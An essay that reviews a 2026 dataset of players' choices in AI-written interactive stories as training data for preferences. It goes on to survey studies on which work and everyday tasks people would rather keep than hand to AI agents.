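In July 2026, Microsoft Research released a dataset of 44,226 choices that 8,167 players made for fun in six interactive stories. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) describes the stories, which were written by the language model GPT-4o and include pictures, video and narration. Each story stops at a turning point, and the player chooses what happens next, usually from four options. The players were unpaid volunteers from a programme in which Xbox users test unreleased material.

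Unlike crosswords, these stories can't be won. Nguyen accepts the criticism that Suits's definition leaves out purely narrative games, and treats make-believe as a separate kind of play. But each choice in a story still selects an event, so a learner could mistake an event that someone wants in the story for one they want in real life.

Xu and colleagues explain how to convert each choice from k options into k − 1 training pairs, each ranking the chosen option above one of the others. If every choice had four options, the dataset would yield 132,678 pairs. Developers can fit a reward model to these pairs or use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on them without a separate reward model.

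In an invented example, a guard blocks a gate, and 40 percent of players set fire to the gate. Another 20 percent talk to the guard, 20 percent climb the wall and 20 percent wait for night. In the pairs that compare fire with talking, fire is chosen twice as often, so a reward model fitted to those pairs scores fire ln 2, or about 0.69, points above talking.

For a system that writes adventure stories, that may be the right score. Players may have wanted an exciting scene, wondered what the guard would do, or decided that their character was a hothead. None of these reasons means they approve of arson, any more than reading murder mysteries means approving of murder. But if a developer added the pairs to a general reward model's training data, the model might learn to favour violent or reckless suggestions elsewhere. Keeping the story attached to each pair should reduce this risk, since the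 model could then learn to favour fires only in adventure stories. Xu and colleagues didn't test how a reward model trained on the pairs would behave outside the games.

The players' options were also far from a neutral sample of what people might want. After the opening scene, GPT-4o was instructed to generate "action-heavy, tense, and cinematic events". An automated filter detected violence, mostly mild, in 31.5 percent of the generated content. Xu and colleagues don't report how often players chose the violent options, and a player who wanted a quiet afternoon may not have had that option.

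Xu and colleagues address part of this problem. They treat entertainment as a separate aim from safety and helpfulness, and caution that the choices of English-speaking gamers aren't a universal baseline for human preference. They also warn that others could use methods for increasing engagement to make products addictive. But they don't warn that a player's choice in a story may be a poor guide to what the player wants in real life. A direct test would be to ask players, just after they burned the gate, what they would want a real traveller to do.

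One of their results gives a reason for caution. The best prediction method was right 38.9 percent of the time when it had a player's earlier choices from the same story, but 29.1 percent when it had only choices from other stories. The method might have missed broad tastes, such as a liking for fights. But if a person's choices in a science-fiction story are little help in predicting his choices in a mystery, they are unlikely to be much help in predicting what he wants from his neighbours.

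### What the predictions show about training

Xu and colleagues held back the last fifth of each player's choices, 8,293 in all, to test how well models could predict them. Matrix factorisation, a standard method in recommender systems, predicted them most accurately. It gives each player and each option a short list of numbers, and predicts choices from how well the lists match.

| Method | What it had to go on | Correct predictions |
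| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorisation | Which options each player had chosen | 37.7% |
| Popularity | Which option players had chosen most often | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | The story, the options and this player's earlier choices | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 without the history | The story and the options | 30.9% |
| A smaller language model trained on the task | The story and the options | 30.0% |
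| Random guessing | Nothing | 25.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that training a model on the preferences of a whole population, as chatbot developers do, may not be enough to capture varied tastes. They add that even very capable models may default to what the majority prefers.

The conclusion is plausible, but these results give it little support. The popularity method makes the same prediction for everyone, so it is a population-level method, and only matrix factorisation beat it. Its advantage was 1.3 percentage points, or about 111 of the 8,293 choices, and the two margins of error overlap. That advantage came entirely from people who had played one story. Among those who had played two or more, popularity did better, by 37.8 percent to 36.8. Xu and colleagues suggest that keen players may experiment with choices that don't fit their own past.

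GPT-5's score doesn't show that it defaults to the majority either. Always picking the option most players liked would have scored 36.4 percent. GPT-5 scored lower, probably because it wasn't told how other players had voted, information the popularity method used. GPT-5 might still favour whatever the people who rated its training data liked, but this experiment can't detect that.

A fairer test would be to train two reward models on everyone's pairs, with only the second given the identity of the player who made each choice. If the second model predicted new choices much better, population-level training would be losing information about individual players' preferences. Comparing a language model before and after training on human preferences would show whether that training makes it worse at recognising unusual tastes.

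### Tasks people would rather keep

An AI that spoils a crossword by solving it does little harm, but AI agents can now also do much of people's paid work and household business. In several recent studies, researchers investigated which of those tasks people would hand over.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. For each task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do it if AI could do all of it. They tended to want this less for tasks they enjoyed more (rank correlation −0.28). In arts, design and media, 17.1 percent of tasks had an average rating above 3, compared with 46.1 percent across all occupations. One worker in that field wanted AI to remove tedious steps but added "No content creation".

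The correlation of −0.28 is modest, and it may be stronger than it would otherwise have been because the survey had workers think about enjoyment and job loss just before they gave their ratings. Workers who feared losing their jobs were also less willing to hand tasks over (−0.22), so a worker's reluctance may reflect her need for the salary more than her enjoyment of the work.

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about everyday tasks outside paid work, such as booking travel, writing stories and keeping a journal. People wanted AI to do none of the task in 10.4 percent of answers about travel, 18.3 percent about creative work and 31.8 percent about mental health and emotional support. Someone would probably gain little from a journal that an AI had written for her, since the point of keeping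 one is usually to think about one's own day.

People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation. Each step up the five-point scale of worry cut the odds of choosing a higher level of automation by about 20 percent. Wheeler and colleagues call what these people could lose the "experiential value of human involvement". Trust mattered much more, with each step up tripling those odds. People who wanted little or no automation could tick "I enjoy doing this task myself" on the questionnaire. The number who did would be the most direct evidence here, but Wheeler and colleagues don't report it.

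An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that someone who turns down its help enjoys the task. A man may do his own tax return because he thinks AI will get it wrong. If so, he should become more willing to hand it over as AI gets more reliable, while the crossword solver should keep refusing help no matter how good the assistant gets.

Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals. All 125 creative workers among them wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60 percent AI and 40 percent their own ideas. These workers may have given up control because it saved time or because competitors were doing the same, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they were insincere about wanting it.

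The surveys asked people to imagine handing over a task. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had students try it. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone and, the next day, a second one with ChatGPT 3.5. One randomly chosen group could only approve or reject what the AI produced. A second group came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI wrote the text. A third group worked with the AI throughout.

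The students who could only approve or reject were the least satisfied, and they didn't finish any faster than the others. Their stories were also worse. Between the two days, their quality ratings fell by 0.43 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those of the group that worked with the AI throughout. They may have disliked the process, the result or both, so their dissatisfaction doesn't establish that people value the writing itself. The experiment also used an old model and didn't let the approve-or-reject group suggest any ideas, a restriction few writers would accept. A better test would use an AI whose own stories were as good as those the students wrote with it, and check whether the students still preferred to take part.

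Developers can't assume that AI will take over only the dull tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers about 171 tasks. The workers associated more creativity, happiness and freedom with the tasks that AI was more likely to affect. The study measured that likelihood with a patent-based index, so this result concerns what AI could do or speed up, not what employers have already automated.

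### When only the result matters

One objection is that people do most tasks for the result, not for enjoyment. They file expense claims to get their money back, and an assistant that left the work to them so they could enjoy it would be useless. The same surveys support this. Workers in Shao and colleagues' study strongly resisted automation, with an average rating of 2 or less, for only 6.16 percent of tasks. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted AI to do a lot or all of the task in 41 percent of answers, and none of it in 16 percent.

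Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, found that the more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do it. A one standard deviation increase in pointlessness raised this wish by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. This study has the same numbers of workers and tasks as Ranjit and colleagues' study and shares some of its researchers, so it probably isn't independent evidence. People may also hand over more as AI improves. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites studies in which willingness to delegate rose with AI's abilities, and warns that what people say in surveys may not match what they do.

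So for most office work, an assistant can reasonably assume at first that people want the result. But wrongly finishing a task can be harder to undo than wrongly leaving it unfinished. If an assistant wrongly leaves an expense claim unfinished, the person can tell it to carry on and loses a few minutes. If it wrongly finishes a crossword, she can't forget the answers, even if she clears the grid. When an assistant isn't sure why someone is doing a task, it should ask before doing anything that would spoil it for them.

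The kind of task won't always show whether a person values the process or the outcome. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *In Defense of Wasting Time*, a review of Nguyen's book about games, observes that striving play occurs in all parts of our lives. Camp, replying to Nguyen, points out that people regularly take up hobbies such as knitting and cooking for health or company. A man may cook on Tuesday because his children are hungry and on Sunday because he likes making risotto. He would be glad if the assistant ordered a pizza on Tuesday, but on Sunday he wants to stir the pot himself, though the assistant could still order the rice and he might be glad of a robot to wash up.
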